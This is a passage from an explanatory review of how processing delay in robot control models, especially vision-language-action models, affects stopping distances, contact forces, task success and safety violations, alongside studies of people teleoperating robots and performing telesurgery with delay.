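These limits are also higher than the speeds drones reach in practice. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) added to the calculation the time a drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. For a pole 6 m ahead, they calculated a limit of 12.0 m/s for a planner that took 65.2 ms per image and 13.5 m/s for their own neural network, which took 10.3 ms. In simulation, the slower planner began to crash above 5 m/s even with perfect distance measurements.

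With realistic measurements, the robot failed completely at 5 m/s and above. It added the pole to its map only after seeing it in two or three images, so its real delay was much longer than its processing time. The delay in these formulas has to include the time it takes to collect every image the robot needs before it acts.

Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position also reduce its safe speed. *Localization matters too* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) models these errors by widening obstacles on the drone's map as the drone approaches, so the drone has to swerve further. The model also requires the drone to straighten out before it reaches the next obstacle. The predicted speeds were within 20% of those in simulation.

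### A safe distance with a proof

The stopping formula assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed during the delay. A robot following an old plan may instead be speeding up. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, cover this case with a proof checked by a computer. Their robot may choose a new path and accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

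*v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) · (Aε²/2 + εv)*

Here *b* is the robot's braking power, *A* is its maximum acceleration and *ε* is the longest time the control loop can take, including sensing, computing and motor delays. If no choice meets this condition, the robot brakes along its previous path, which it has already found to be safe.

If *A* is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary stopping distance. For a robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², with an *ε* of 400 ms, the stopping distance is 1.8 m. If the robot can accelerate at 2 m/s², it may reach 2.8 m/s before its next decision, and the safe distance grows to 2.92 m. If a person is also walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, the safe distance grows to 5.8 m, because the person keeps approaching while the robot reacts and brakes.

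For moving obstacles, the proof guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if contact happens, so someone could still walk into it. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stricter version in which the robot leaves the other party enough room to react and stop.

The proof does not depend on how the robot chooses its movements, as long as something checks each choice against the condition. A VLA could therefore propose the movements, but the proof would hold only if the check always ran on time and the robot's brakes and sensors performed as assumed.

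### Keeping away from a person

Industrial robots that share a workspace with people have a similar rule. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets a protective separation distance, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes as the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before it hits someone. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out its six terms. Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, write them in one line:

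*S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r*

Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop once it starts braking. The person's speed is 1.6 m/s, the value the specification uses when the robot does not measure it.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v_h(T_r + T_s)* | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (*T_r* + 0.3) m |
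| *v_r·T_r* | Distance the robot covers before it starts braking | 1 × *T_r* m |
| *S_s* | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Left out |
| *Z_d* | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Left out |
| *Z_r* | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Left out |

The total is 0.63 m plus 2.6 m for every second of reaction time. With a gap of 1 m, the robot can take about 140 ms to react. Allowing 10 cm for the omitted terms would reduce this to about 104 ms.

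A robot can also slow down to make up for a long reaction time, but only within limits. The last column below gives the highest speed the formula allows with a 1 m gap, assuming the arm always brakes equally hard.

| Reaction time | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Highest speed with a 1 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.76 m | 1.28 m/s |
| 100 ms | 0.89 m | 1.12 m/s |
| 400 ms | 1.67 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 600 ms | 2.19 m | 0.04 m/s |

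If the robot takes more than 625 ms to react, a person a metre away can reach it before it reacts, however slowly it is moving. The robot would therefore have to stand still whenever someone was within a metre.

A delay adds even more distance when the robot is fast. At 5 m/s, each additional 100 ms of reaction time adds 66 cm. Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate that a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, needs only 0.236 m of separation at this speed, but they assume a reaction time of 4 ms. That covers two cycles of the robot's controller but not the time a sensor needs to detect the person. Their stopping distance of 5 cm also looks optimistic, since braking steadily from 5 m/s in the 100 ms they allow would take 25 cm.

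The formula uses the reaction time of whatever detects the person and triggers the stop. If that is the robot's VLA, the formula includes the VLA's full worst-case reaction time, but if a separate laser scanner can stop the arm, the VLA's latency is not included.

The sensor also needs enough range. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a sensitive robot skin that detects objects only 2 to 5 cm away. Someone approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 5 cm in about 31 ms, so such a skin cannot keep a fast arm from touching a person, however quickly the controller responds.

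*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robot systems and their integration, now includes part of the content of ISO/TS 15066 (2016). These standards focus on industrial workplaces, and ISO 10218-1, which covers the robots themselves, excludes household robots and service robots that deal with the public. Developers of home robots can still use the separation formula as a guide.

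### When the robot may touch someone

Some tasks bring a person and a robot too close for a separation rule to work. ISO/TS 15066 therefore also allows contact if the robot stays within force and pressure limits, as *The future of robotic disassembly* explains. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that operators typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace.

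A delay matters here because an arm may keep pushing after it has made contact. As an illustration, suppose a stiff arm presses a hand against a table while following an old command to move down at 0.1 m/s. The arm and the hand together act like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, so each extra millimetre adds 5 N. If the arm takes 400 ms to react, it moves another 4 cm, and the force grows by

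*5,000 N/m × 0.1 m/s × 0.4 s = 200 N*

This force is roughly the weight of a 20 kg object. The calculation assumes that the motors are strong enough and the hand cannot slip away. A real hand would get stiffer as the arm compressed it. The force also depends on how far the old plan continues. If the planned movement ended 1 cm below the point of contact, the force would stop growing at 50 N, however late the next plan arrived.

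Engineers can reduce this force by making the arm compliant, so that it gives way when something pushes back. Some arms have physical springs, and others imitate a spring by adjusting motor torque. If the arm in the example had a stiffness of 500 N/m in series with the original 5,000 N/m, the same 4 cm of movement would add only about 18 N. However, the arm would be less precise, and would sag by about 2 cm if it picked up a 1 kg object whose weight its controller did not compensate for.

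If the controller limits the arm's force to 50 N, the arm in the example reaches that limit after 100 ms, and a longer delay no longer increases the force. The delay can still prolong the contact, which matters if a hand is trapped. The limit must run in a fast local loop because the force in this example grows by 500 N every second. A force controller that responds in 10 ms overshoots by about 5 N, while one that waits 400 ms for a VLA overshoots by 200 N.

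A faster VLA or a faster stop does little to reduce the force of the initial impact. If the moving part of an arm behaves like a 5 kg mass and hits the same 5,000 N/m spring at 1 m/s, the force peaks at about 158 N after only 50 ms. Most current VLAs would not have finished processing an image of the contact by then. To limit the peak force, the arm has to be slow, light or padded before it touches anyone.

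Force limits are also not enough for sharp tools, because a small force on a blade's edge produces very high pressure. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes an arm that has limits on joint speed and torque and can stop at once. The robot also detects unexpected contact, but it mainly avoids hitting people by staying within a safe region above the cutting board.

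### What the formulas leave out

All the distance formulas assume that the robot detects a person as soon as they come within range. But a VLA may process an image that shows a hand and still not change its plan. The delay then lasts until a later image changes the plan, and if none does, the robot never reacts.

The range can be very short in a cluttered room. Suppose a hand appears from behind a box 10 cm from the gripper. Even if the hand stays still, the arm from the separation example can stop in time only if it is moving at 0.55 m/s or less with a 100 ms delay, or 0.23 m/s or less with a 400 ms delay. Mitsch and colleagues require that a robot with a limited field of view can always stop within the area it can see, because an obstacle may be just outside it.

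The formulas also need a guaranteed maximum latency. Suppose a robot reacts within 100 ms in 999 of every 1,000 model runs but takes 500 ms in the remaining one. Its average reaction time is 100.4 ms, which in the separation example calls for a gap of 0.89 m, but a 500 ms reaction calls for 1.93 m. A robot that starts two runs a second would have about seven slow runs an hour, and during each one a 0.89 m gap would be too small to protect a person.

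Mitsch and colleagues point out that their robot would be unsafe without an upper limit on *ε*, because its controller might never run. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) addresses the same problem for an air taxi whose main flight software varies widely in latency. The paper calculates the stopping distance from the maximum latency of a separate safety layer that must meet a hard deadline.

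Testing alone cannot guarantee a maximum delay, since a later run may be slower than the slowest of 10,000 test runs. A developer can instead set a deadline and have a timer stop the robot if new actions have not arrived by then. The formulas can then use the deadline in place of the unknown maximum, provided the timer and the brakes work without the model.

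## What have experiments on delayed robot models found?

Delay makes robot models fail more often when the objects they handle are moving. In one simulated task, 100 ms of latency cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Far fewer experiments have measured whether delay also makes robots more dangerous. In the main one, a 400 ms delay did little harm while the robot's camera was in its usual place, but a great deal after the camera had moved.

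### Why most benchmarks hide the delay

Researchers usually compare VLAs on simulated tasks such as LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop chores from 2023. The simulator pauses while the model computes, so a model that takes three seconds per run can score as well as one that takes 30 ms. Even if the simulator kept running, most of these tasks would not reveal the effects of late actions, because only the robot moves.

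*Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) introduces the ReflexBench benchmark, in which the simulated world keeps running during inference. Its six tasks include picking a cube off a conveyor belt, catching a ball and pushing a peg into a rotating socket. Three models that averaged about 97% on LIBERO averaged 30–37% on ReflexBench. VLA-Adapter had the highest LIBERO score of the three but the lowest ReflexBench score of all seven models tested.

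That gap overstates the effect of latency, because the new tasks are also harder in other ways. No model caught the ball in more than 7.3% of attempts, and a faster computer probably would not have raised that rate much. When Chen and colleagues cut their own model's latency from 125 to 65 ms, its success rate on the conveyor belt rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. The 73.8% figure varied by about four points between repeated runs, so the gain could be chance.

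Some researchers deliberately leave latency out of their tests. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests how well VLAs cope with changes to a robot's hardware, and its pilot version included commands that arrived 50 to 400 ms late. The final benchmark drops this test because an engineer can remove such a delay without changing the model, so the test "measures the executor, not the policy". That is a fair reason when ranking models, but a person standing next to a robot is exposed to the whole system, including any delay that nobody has removed.

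### How much success a delay costs

Wen and colleagues designed VLALagBench to isolate the effect of latency. They adapted four LIBERO tasks so that the target moves around a closed path at constant speed. The robot drops a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket, sets a bowl down on a moving plate, lifts a bowl off a moving cabinet, or opens a drawer in a moving cabinet. Target speeds range from 0.001 m/s, which is almost still, to 0.2 m/s, an eighth of the walking speed in the separation formula.

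The benchmark covers three openly available VLAs: π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2. All three succeed about 97% of the time in the original, static tasks. The simulated robot took 20 actions a second, normally five from each chunk, with up to 250 ms of added latency. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts. Pauses for inference did not count towards the time limit, so a robot could not fail merely by being slow.

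With nearly still targets, 200 ms of latency under synchronous execution changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When targets moved at 0.1 m/s, 100 ms of latency cut its success rate at setting the bowl on the plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at lifting the bowl off the cabinet fell much less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Wen and colleagues trace these losses to two causes. One is that the robot acts on old observations, which matters most when a task needs precision. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and a plate moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm in 200 ms. The basket allows more error because its opening is 12.2 cm wide.

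The other cause is that the robot pauses during each model run. π0.5 learned from demonstrations with still objects, and it moves the robot's hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target is moving. With 200 ms of latency, the pauses cut the hand's average approach speed by 34% in the basket task, so the hand falls behind the basket. In the drawer task, it cannot keep up with the handle.

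To separate the two causes, Wen and colleagues compared synchronous execution with two kinds of asynchronous execution. In one of them, lazy mode, the robot starts the next model run just early enough for the new chunk to arrive when the current actions run out. This removes the pauses but leaves the average action age unchanged. With the basket moving at 0.1 m/s and a latency of 200 ms, lazy mode raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57% to 92%, so pauses had caused much of the loss for these two models. GR00T N1.7 barely improved, from 30% to 32%.

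In continuous mode, the robot starts a new model run as soon as the last one ends, so it acts on more recent observations if the latency is short. At 50 ms of latency, the average action age is 50 ms, compared with 150 ms in lazy mode. A synchronous robot with no latency averages 100 ms because it carries out five actions from each image. On a plate moving at 0.125 m/s, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time in continuous mode with 50 ms of latency, and 51.5% in synchronous mode with none.

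Continuous mode's advantage requires 20 model runs a second, compared with four in lazy mode, and it shrinks as latency grows. At 200 ms of latency, the average action age is 275 ms in continuous mode and 300 ms in lazy mode.

Asynchronous execution can also do worse than pausing. With a plate moving at 0.2 m/s and 250 ms of latency, π0.5 succeeded 19% of the time in synchronous mode and about 7% in both asynchronous modes. Chen and colleagues found that on two of their tasks, asynchronous execution of SmolVLA, a small VLA, beat synchronous execution when the model ran often but did worse when the model ran rarely.

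Delay can lower a robot's success rate even when the scene hardly changes. With a latency of 250 ms and a nearly still basket, π0.5's success rate fell from 93% to 76% in both asynchronous modes, but only to 91% in synchronous mode. In the asynchronous modes, the robot used the sixth to tenth actions of each chunk instead of the first five, and the later actions are probably less accurate.

### Predicting the loss

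Latency makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues use this similarity to predict success at latencies they have not measured. They convert each delay into an equivalent target speed and look up the success rate at that speed with no latency:

*equivalent speed = actual speed × (1 + a × increase in action age + b × pause)*

The increase in action age is relative to the average age without latency, so it equals 1 if the age doubles. The pause is the number of control steps the robot spends waiting per action it carries out. The coefficients *a* and *b* describe how sensitive a model is to each cause in a given task.

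For example, 100 ms of latency in synchronous mode doubles the average action age from 100 to 200 ms. It also adds two steps of waiting for every five actions, a ratio of 0.4. For the plate task, this gives 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.4, or about 1.46, so a plate moving at 0.1 m/s is as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s with no latency. The last column of the table below repeats this calculation for all four tasks.

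| Task | Sensitivity of π0.5 to action age (*a*) | Sensitivity to pauses (*b*) | Equivalent speed of a 0.1 m/s target with 100 ms latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop into moving basket | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.128 m/s |
| Set down on moving plate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.146 m/s |
| Lift off moving cabinet | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.126 m/s |
| Open moving drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 0.153 m/s |

Wen and colleagues fitted the formula to results at 0, 100 and 200 ms, then tested it at 50, 150 and 250 ms. The typical error (root mean square) was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Even a perfect formula would have missed by about four points, because 200 attempts give only an approximate success rate.

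The formula failed for GR00T N1.7, because the fitted values imply that older observations help the robot hit the plate, which makes no physical sense. This model performed poorly when the target started from an unfamiliar position. It succeeded only 56% of the time even with a nearly still plate and no latency, so target speed was not its main problem.

Where the formula works, it can predict how the choice of hardware affects the success rate. For a plate moving at 0.075 m/s, Wen and colleagues compared several ways of running π0.5, each in its best execution mode. With the latency of a nearby RTX 4090 on Wi-Fi (38 ms), the formula predicted 92.3% success and the simulation gave 95.0%. With the latency of a distant datacenter (218 ms), the formula predicted 46.1% and the simulation gave 41.5%.

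### Other simulators and a real arm

*DynamicVLA* tests models on its own benchmark, Dynamic Object Manipulation (DOM), in which objects move at up to 1 m/s while the model computes. Nine existing methods, fine-tuned on the benchmark's data, succeeded in 0.4% to 13.6% of attempts, and DynamicVLA succeeded in 47.1%. DynamicVLA's faster image encoder contributed to the difference. With a slower encoder, its latency rose from 226 to 523 ms and its success rate fell to 28.9%. The two encoders also process images differently, so latency may not explain the whole drop.

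DynamicVLA succeeded more often with three quarters of its language model's layers than with a quarter or all of them. The three-quarter version had a latency of 317 ms and succeeded 48.4% of the time. The fastest version, with a quarter of the layers, had a latency of 127 ms and succeeded 44.2% of the time, while the full model took 373 ms and succeeded 42.1% of the time. Making a model smaller to reduce its latency may therefore result in fewer late actions but more wrong ones.

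Wen and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with DynamicVLA in a different simulator, Isaac Sim, and measured the target speed at which the robot succeeded half the time. With 240 ms of latency in synchronous mode, that speed fell from 0.21 to 0.13 m/s for dropping a can into a moving box, and from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s for picking up a moving can. Pauses were the main problem in picking up the can, whereas π0.5 had been more sensitive to old observations in its grasping task. Whether pauses or old observations matter more apparently depends on the model as well as the task.

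MolmoAct2 also controlled a physical SO-101, a small robot arm, while a motor pulled objects along a 30 cm path. Latencies were 267, 367 and 467 ms, all above the model's own median of 209 ms. With still objects, the robot succeeded in every attempt at every latency. With a small bag moving at 0.02 m/s, it succeeded in three of five attempts at 267 ms and none of five at 467 ms.

Asynchronous execution also helped on the real arm. When the robot had to drop the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s, it succeeded in two of five attempts in synchronous mode, four in lazy mode and all five in continuous mode, all at 267 ms. Five attempts per mode are too few to measure the size of these effects, but the trend matches the simulations. The speeds were also very low. A person's hand can easily move 20 times as fast as that bowl.

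### Failure and danger are different measures

VLALagBench, ReflexBench and DOM all score success, so they show that delay makes robots less capable but not how often it makes them dangerous. A robot that stops short of a moving plate has failed at its task, but safely. If a robot knocks a glass off the table and then places the bowl correctly, a success rate would still count that as a success.

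The failures counted in these experiments include very different events. In the real-robot trials on DOM, the arm stopped and returned to a safe position if its predicted movement would leave a permitted area, and the researchers recorded the attempt as failed. In the Isaac Sim tests, DynamicVLA failed in 54 of 200 attempts with a nearly still box and 120 ms of latency in continuous mode. In 36 of those failures, the robot opened its gripper while the can of soup was more than 3 cm up and more than 20 cm from the box. Dropping a can of soup is usually harmless, but the success rate would be the same if the robot dropped a pan of hot oil, which could burn someone.

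*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing benchmarks without changing the tasks. On LIBERO, the checks detect contact forces above 200 N, other objects moved by more than 5 mm, and tilted or slipping loads, among other things. Fifteen models each succeeded in more than 90% of attempts but broke at least one rule in 18–28% of them. The models also ranked differently on success than on safety. GR00T N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA's, but it completed fewer attempts without a violation (72.0% against 77.4%).

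Failed attempts can also be unsafe. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) counts unsafe successes and unsafe failures separately. For its four main models, 6–12% of all attempts were unsafe successes and 15–37% were unsafe failures. A complete safety test therefore has to record what happens during both successful and failed attempts.

*LIBERO-LQ* measures how delay affects the way a robot moves. It adds latency to LIBERO tasks and records jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), oscillation of the robot's hand, path length and energy use. Delay led to stop-and-go motion, oscillation and wasted movement even where success rates stayed similar, and asynchronous execution made the motion smoother. The project page gives no figures for the size of these effects. Jerky motion is only a warning sign, but it could matter if the robot is carrying a hot drink or working next to someone's face.

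The scenes in VLALagBench and SafeVLA-Bench contain no people. No documented case links a robot injury to inference delay.

### Delay and a moved camera

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, measured safety violations directly. They ran π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks in which the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. The bowl and plate stay still unless the robot moves them. They rotated the main camera around the table by 0°, 30°, 45° or 60°, left the wrist camera unchanged, and added a delay of 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 ms. Each of the 20 combinations used the same 200 starting situations and the same random numbers, for a total of 4,000 episodes.

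An episode counted as a violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 N. Objects that touched the bowl or plate at the start, such as a box under the bowl, did not count. The force limit is about 1.5 times the highest force in normal trial runs, so it marks unusual behaviour rather than a threshold for injury.

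In one episode, the robot succeeded safely with a 400 ms delay, and again with the camera rotated by 60°. With both changes, the arm swept across the table, knocked another bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 N. The full results show the same pattern:

| Camera rotation | Violations, no delay | Violations, 200 ms | Violations, 400 ms | Success, no delay | Success, 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
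| 0° | 4.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 97.0% | 91.5% |
| 30° | 7.5% | 8.0% | 17.5% | 89.0% | 45.0% |
| 45° | 6.0% | 13.5% | 35.5% | 76.0% | 22.5% |
| 60° | 21.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 6.0% |

To find out how much of the risk comes from the combination, Liu and Thapa Magar calculate an interaction:

*interaction = rate with both − rate with rotation only − rate with delay only + rate with neither*

With a 60° rotation and a 400 ms delay, the violation rate was 58.5%, compared with 21.5% and 8.0% with only one of the two and 4.5% with neither. If the two effects simply added, the combined rate would have been 25%. The interaction, which is the difference between the observed and predicted rates, was therefore 33.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 25 to 43). It was positive in all ten tasks, ranging from 5 to 70 points. With a 200 ms delay, close to the 221 ms that π0.5 took on the researchers'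 RTX 3080, the interaction was 16.5 points.

The 45° results may be more useful to a developer, because a robot that succeeds only 57.5% of the time would probably never be deployed. Tests would show a violation rate of 6.0% with only the rotated camera and 8.0% with only the delay. Neither result would give a developer much reason to expect the 35.5% rate that occurs with both.

This could happen because both conditions reduce the same safety margin. Suppose a gripper normally passes 3 cm from a glass, and a rotated camera and a delay each shift its path 2 cm closer. The gripper misses the glass under either condition alone but hits it when they are combined.

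The gap varies between episodes. If it is under 2 cm in 5% of episodes and under 4 cm in 30%, each condition alone causes a collision in 5% of episodes and the combination in 30%. Adding the separate risks would give only 10%. This happens when very small gaps are rarer than moderate ones. If 60% of gaps were under 2 cm, the separate risks would add up to 120%, so the combined risk would have to be lower than their sum.

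Liu and Thapa Magar prove this argument under stated assumptions, but they did not measure the margins. They found that rotating the camera made π0.5's plans less consistent, with the disagreement between successive chunks more than doubling from 0° to 60° when there was no delay. However, at a given camera angle, delay did not do the most harm in the episodes with the least consistent plans. A robot that monitored only the consistency of its plans would therefore miss many of the dangerous cases.

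Delay increased failures and safety violations by different amounts. At 30°, a 400 ms delay lowered success by 44 percentage points but raised violations by only 10, so most of the extra failures broke no safety rule. At 60°, the share of failed episodes with a violation rose from 44% to 62%. The increase in failures alone would have raised the violation rate from 21.5% to about 41%, but it reached 58.5% because failures were also more likely to include a violation. Failed episodes ran for the full 14 seconds, which gave the robot more time to hit something.

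The rate of unsafe successes stayed between 0.5% and 5% in every combination of delay and rotation, although Liu and Thapa Magar had expected before the main experiment that it would rise. Fan and colleagues found many more unsafe successes on LIBERO, partly because they used stricter rules. They rated 15% of π0.5's attempts on the same group of tasks as unsafe, while Liu and Thapa Magar recorded violations in 4.5% of episodes under normal conditions. Violation rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, but changes within one study are still informative.

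The experiment covers one model, one set of simulated tasks and one kind of disturbance. The delay was artificial and constant, so the results don't cover jitter or long stalls. The model's fine-tuning data came from a single camera position with no delay, so other camera positions and delay were both unfamiliar to it. Liu and Thapa Magar expect that training on varied views and delays would reduce the interaction without removing it, but nobody has tested this.

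## What do studies of people operating robots with a delay show?

People can control a robot accurately through a delay of several seconds if nothing else in the scene moves, because they can stop and wait to see the result of each movement. Much shorter delays cause trouble when the target moves or the robot has to keep moving. In the experiments below, people's performance first worsened measurably at delays of 70 to 300 ms, a range that includes the latencies of many VLAs.

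### Move and wait

In the early 1960s, engineers wanted people on Earth to control machines on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so an operator sees the result of a command at least 2.6 seconds after sending it. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had volunteers use a simple remote arm to grasp a small block, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds.

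*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators, without instruction, settled on a strategy called move and wait. They made a small movement, stopped until the delayed picture showed the result, and then made another.

Move and wait preserves accuracy because the operator sees the result of each movement before starting the next. If each movement misses by a fifth of its length, a gripper that starts 10 cm from its target is 2 cm away after one movement, 4 mm after two and less than 1 mm after three, however long the delay is. The operator never corrects an error that an earlier command is already removing, so the growing swings of an unstable control loop cannot start.

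The delay costs time instead:

*time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)*

With a delay of 3.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a 5-second task that needs 12 waits takes about 49 seconds.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) found a similar increase with a more capable arm. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg while watching a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. All three chose the move-and-wait strategy, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay. The delay affected precise positioning most because it needed many small movements, each followed by a wait.

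These times cover only successful attempts, because Black stopped and later repeated any trial in which a student made a serious error. The students had no sense of touch through the controls. They sometimes pressed the gripper against the table so hard that it could not slide, and some of these errors went uncorrected for several cycles of moving and waiting. A person's hand under the gripper could have stayed trapped for 10 seconds or more.

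### When the target moves

Waiting does not help if the target moves in the meantime. After a 3.5-second wait, a target moving at 10 cm per second is 35 cm from where the picture shows it. Even if the delay is only 400 ms and each movement takes 200 ms, an operator using move and wait can get within 1 cm of the target only if it moves slower than about 1.7 cm per second. If the target is faster, the operator has to predict where it will be.

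Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, tested how well two engineering students could track moving targets. In one version, a student turned a knob to keep a line on a screen aligned with another line that wandered from side to side. The student turned the knob too far to catch up, then tried to stop early to avoid overshooting. With a three-second delay and the target at half its full speed, the controlled line moved almost exactly opposite to the target. The fastest part of the target's motion repeated every 7.5 seconds, so the delay and the student's reaction time together came to nearly half a cycle.

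One student scored little better with a 250 ms delay than with a 500 ms delay, and sometimes worse. Adams suggests that people have trouble recognizing such a short delay, and that they overcorrect because the controls feel sluggish. The students worked through the delays from shortest to longest, so inexperience may also have contributed to the result at 250 ms.

### Driving with a delay

A driver can often slow down without stopping. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to drive a simulated mobile robot along a set route as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers delayed the joystick commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms, and measured the robot's average speed, its distance from the ideal path and the drivers' brain activity.

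The drivers slowed down as the delay grew, but they also strayed further from the path. For both measures, the first significant change from one delay to the next came between 200 and 300 ms. Brain signals associated with mental effort changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms. The drivers may therefore have been working harder even at delays too short to make their driving noticeably worse.

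Chen and colleagues conclude that delays beyond about 400 ms probably don't slow drivers any further, because speeds at 400 and 500 ms did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because the study had only ten drivers. The confidence interval for the difference is centred on a further drop in speed, about 60% as large as the drop between 200 and 300 ms. They also suggest 400 ms as a maximum allowable delay, although speed and accuracy were both already worse at 300 ms.

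Another driving experiment points to a similar range. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an aid that predicts the path a remote driver intends to take and steers the vehicle along it. The aid improved driving in a simulator when the delay was longer than 200 ms. It made no useful difference at shorter delays, which the drivers could adapt to by themselves.

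### Surgery at a distance

In telesurgery, a surgeon controls a robot that operates on a patient somewhere else. The patient's organs move with each breath, so the surgeon cannot always wait for a still picture. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) imitated this movement with a platform that slid back and forth 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 cm. Their 34 participants included medical students, junior doctors and surgeons, but only five had experience of robotic surgery. Each person did four tasks with delays of up to 300 ms.

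| Task | No delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put forceps into numbered holes | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s |
| Grasp a rope at marked points | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s |
| Move sticks between holes | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s |
| Move rings using both hands | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s |

Nankaku and colleagues conclude that a delay of up to 100 ms may be acceptable. That is a judgement about how much slowing to accept, because tasks already took 13–24% longer with a 70 ms delay. One of their reasons is that the five robotic surgeons took about as long with a 100 ms delay as beginners did with no delay. A comparison with so few surgeons could easily miss a real difference. The participants also knew how long each delay was and always went from the shortest to the longest, so practice may have hidden some of the delay's effect.

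Errors such as dropped rings rose steeply only when the delay increased from 200 to 300 ms. At delays up to 200 ms, the participants seem to have avoided many errors by taking more time. If the platform moved smoothly, its top speed was about 1.3 cm per second, so it travelled up to 1.3 mm during a 100 ms delay and 3.8 mm during a 300 ms delay.

Earlier experiments had suggested much looser limits. Nankaku and colleagues list values of 200, 250, 300 and 500 ms, all from tests with still targets. Qureshi, Manalastas and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*, cite limits of about 600 and 700 ms. They attribute the disagreement to differences in tasks, equipment and simulations.

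Much of the spread in delay limits comes from what the researchers measured. In the moving-platform experiment, the limit would be below 70 ms if no slowing were acceptable, but 200 ms or more if only a sharp rise in errors counted. The limit is higher still if surgeons only have to be able to finish a task. Chia, Suda and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*, cite an experiment in which finishing became impossible only beyond 800 ms.

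The effect of a delay also depends on the task. With a short delay, a surgeon can still move an instrument straight to its target, but with a longer one the instrument swings back and forth around it. Small targets then take longer to hit, and the surgeon can't stop and wait if the target is moving. The robotic surgeons' results suggest that training can offset some of the loss in performance.

Studies also differ in which delays they count. The moving-platform figures include video processing but leave out the robot's mechanical delay, which was usually below 100 ms. A 100 ms limit in that experiment could therefore mean a total delay of almost 200 ms between the surgeon's movement and the video showing its result.

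In a letter titled *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about telesurgery exceed the evidence. They consider delays below 200 ms ideal and delays of 200–320 ms possibly manageable, but they present no new data. Successful operations also leave the effect of delay uncertain. Chia and colleagues used a console in Singapore to remove parts of the stomachs of three pigs in Japan, with a delay of 107 ms and no complications during surgery. In separate suturing tests, surgeons performed about equally well at 107 and 132 ms, but the tests had no condition without a delay, so they cannot show how a 107 ms delay affects performance.

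The studies also include few human patients. One team completed 11 operations between continents with delays of 46–167 ms and no adverse events. Even if 20% of such operations had adverse events, a series of 11 would have none about 9% of the time.

### When the connection fails

A short delay does not help if the connection breaks. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations between two hospitals about 5 km apart, with a delay of only about 12 ms. Near the end of the first operation, a prostate removal, a cable came loose on the patient's side, and the surgeon's commands stopped reaching the robot even though the network was still working. A surgeon at the bedside took over and completed the last ten minutes or so without complications.

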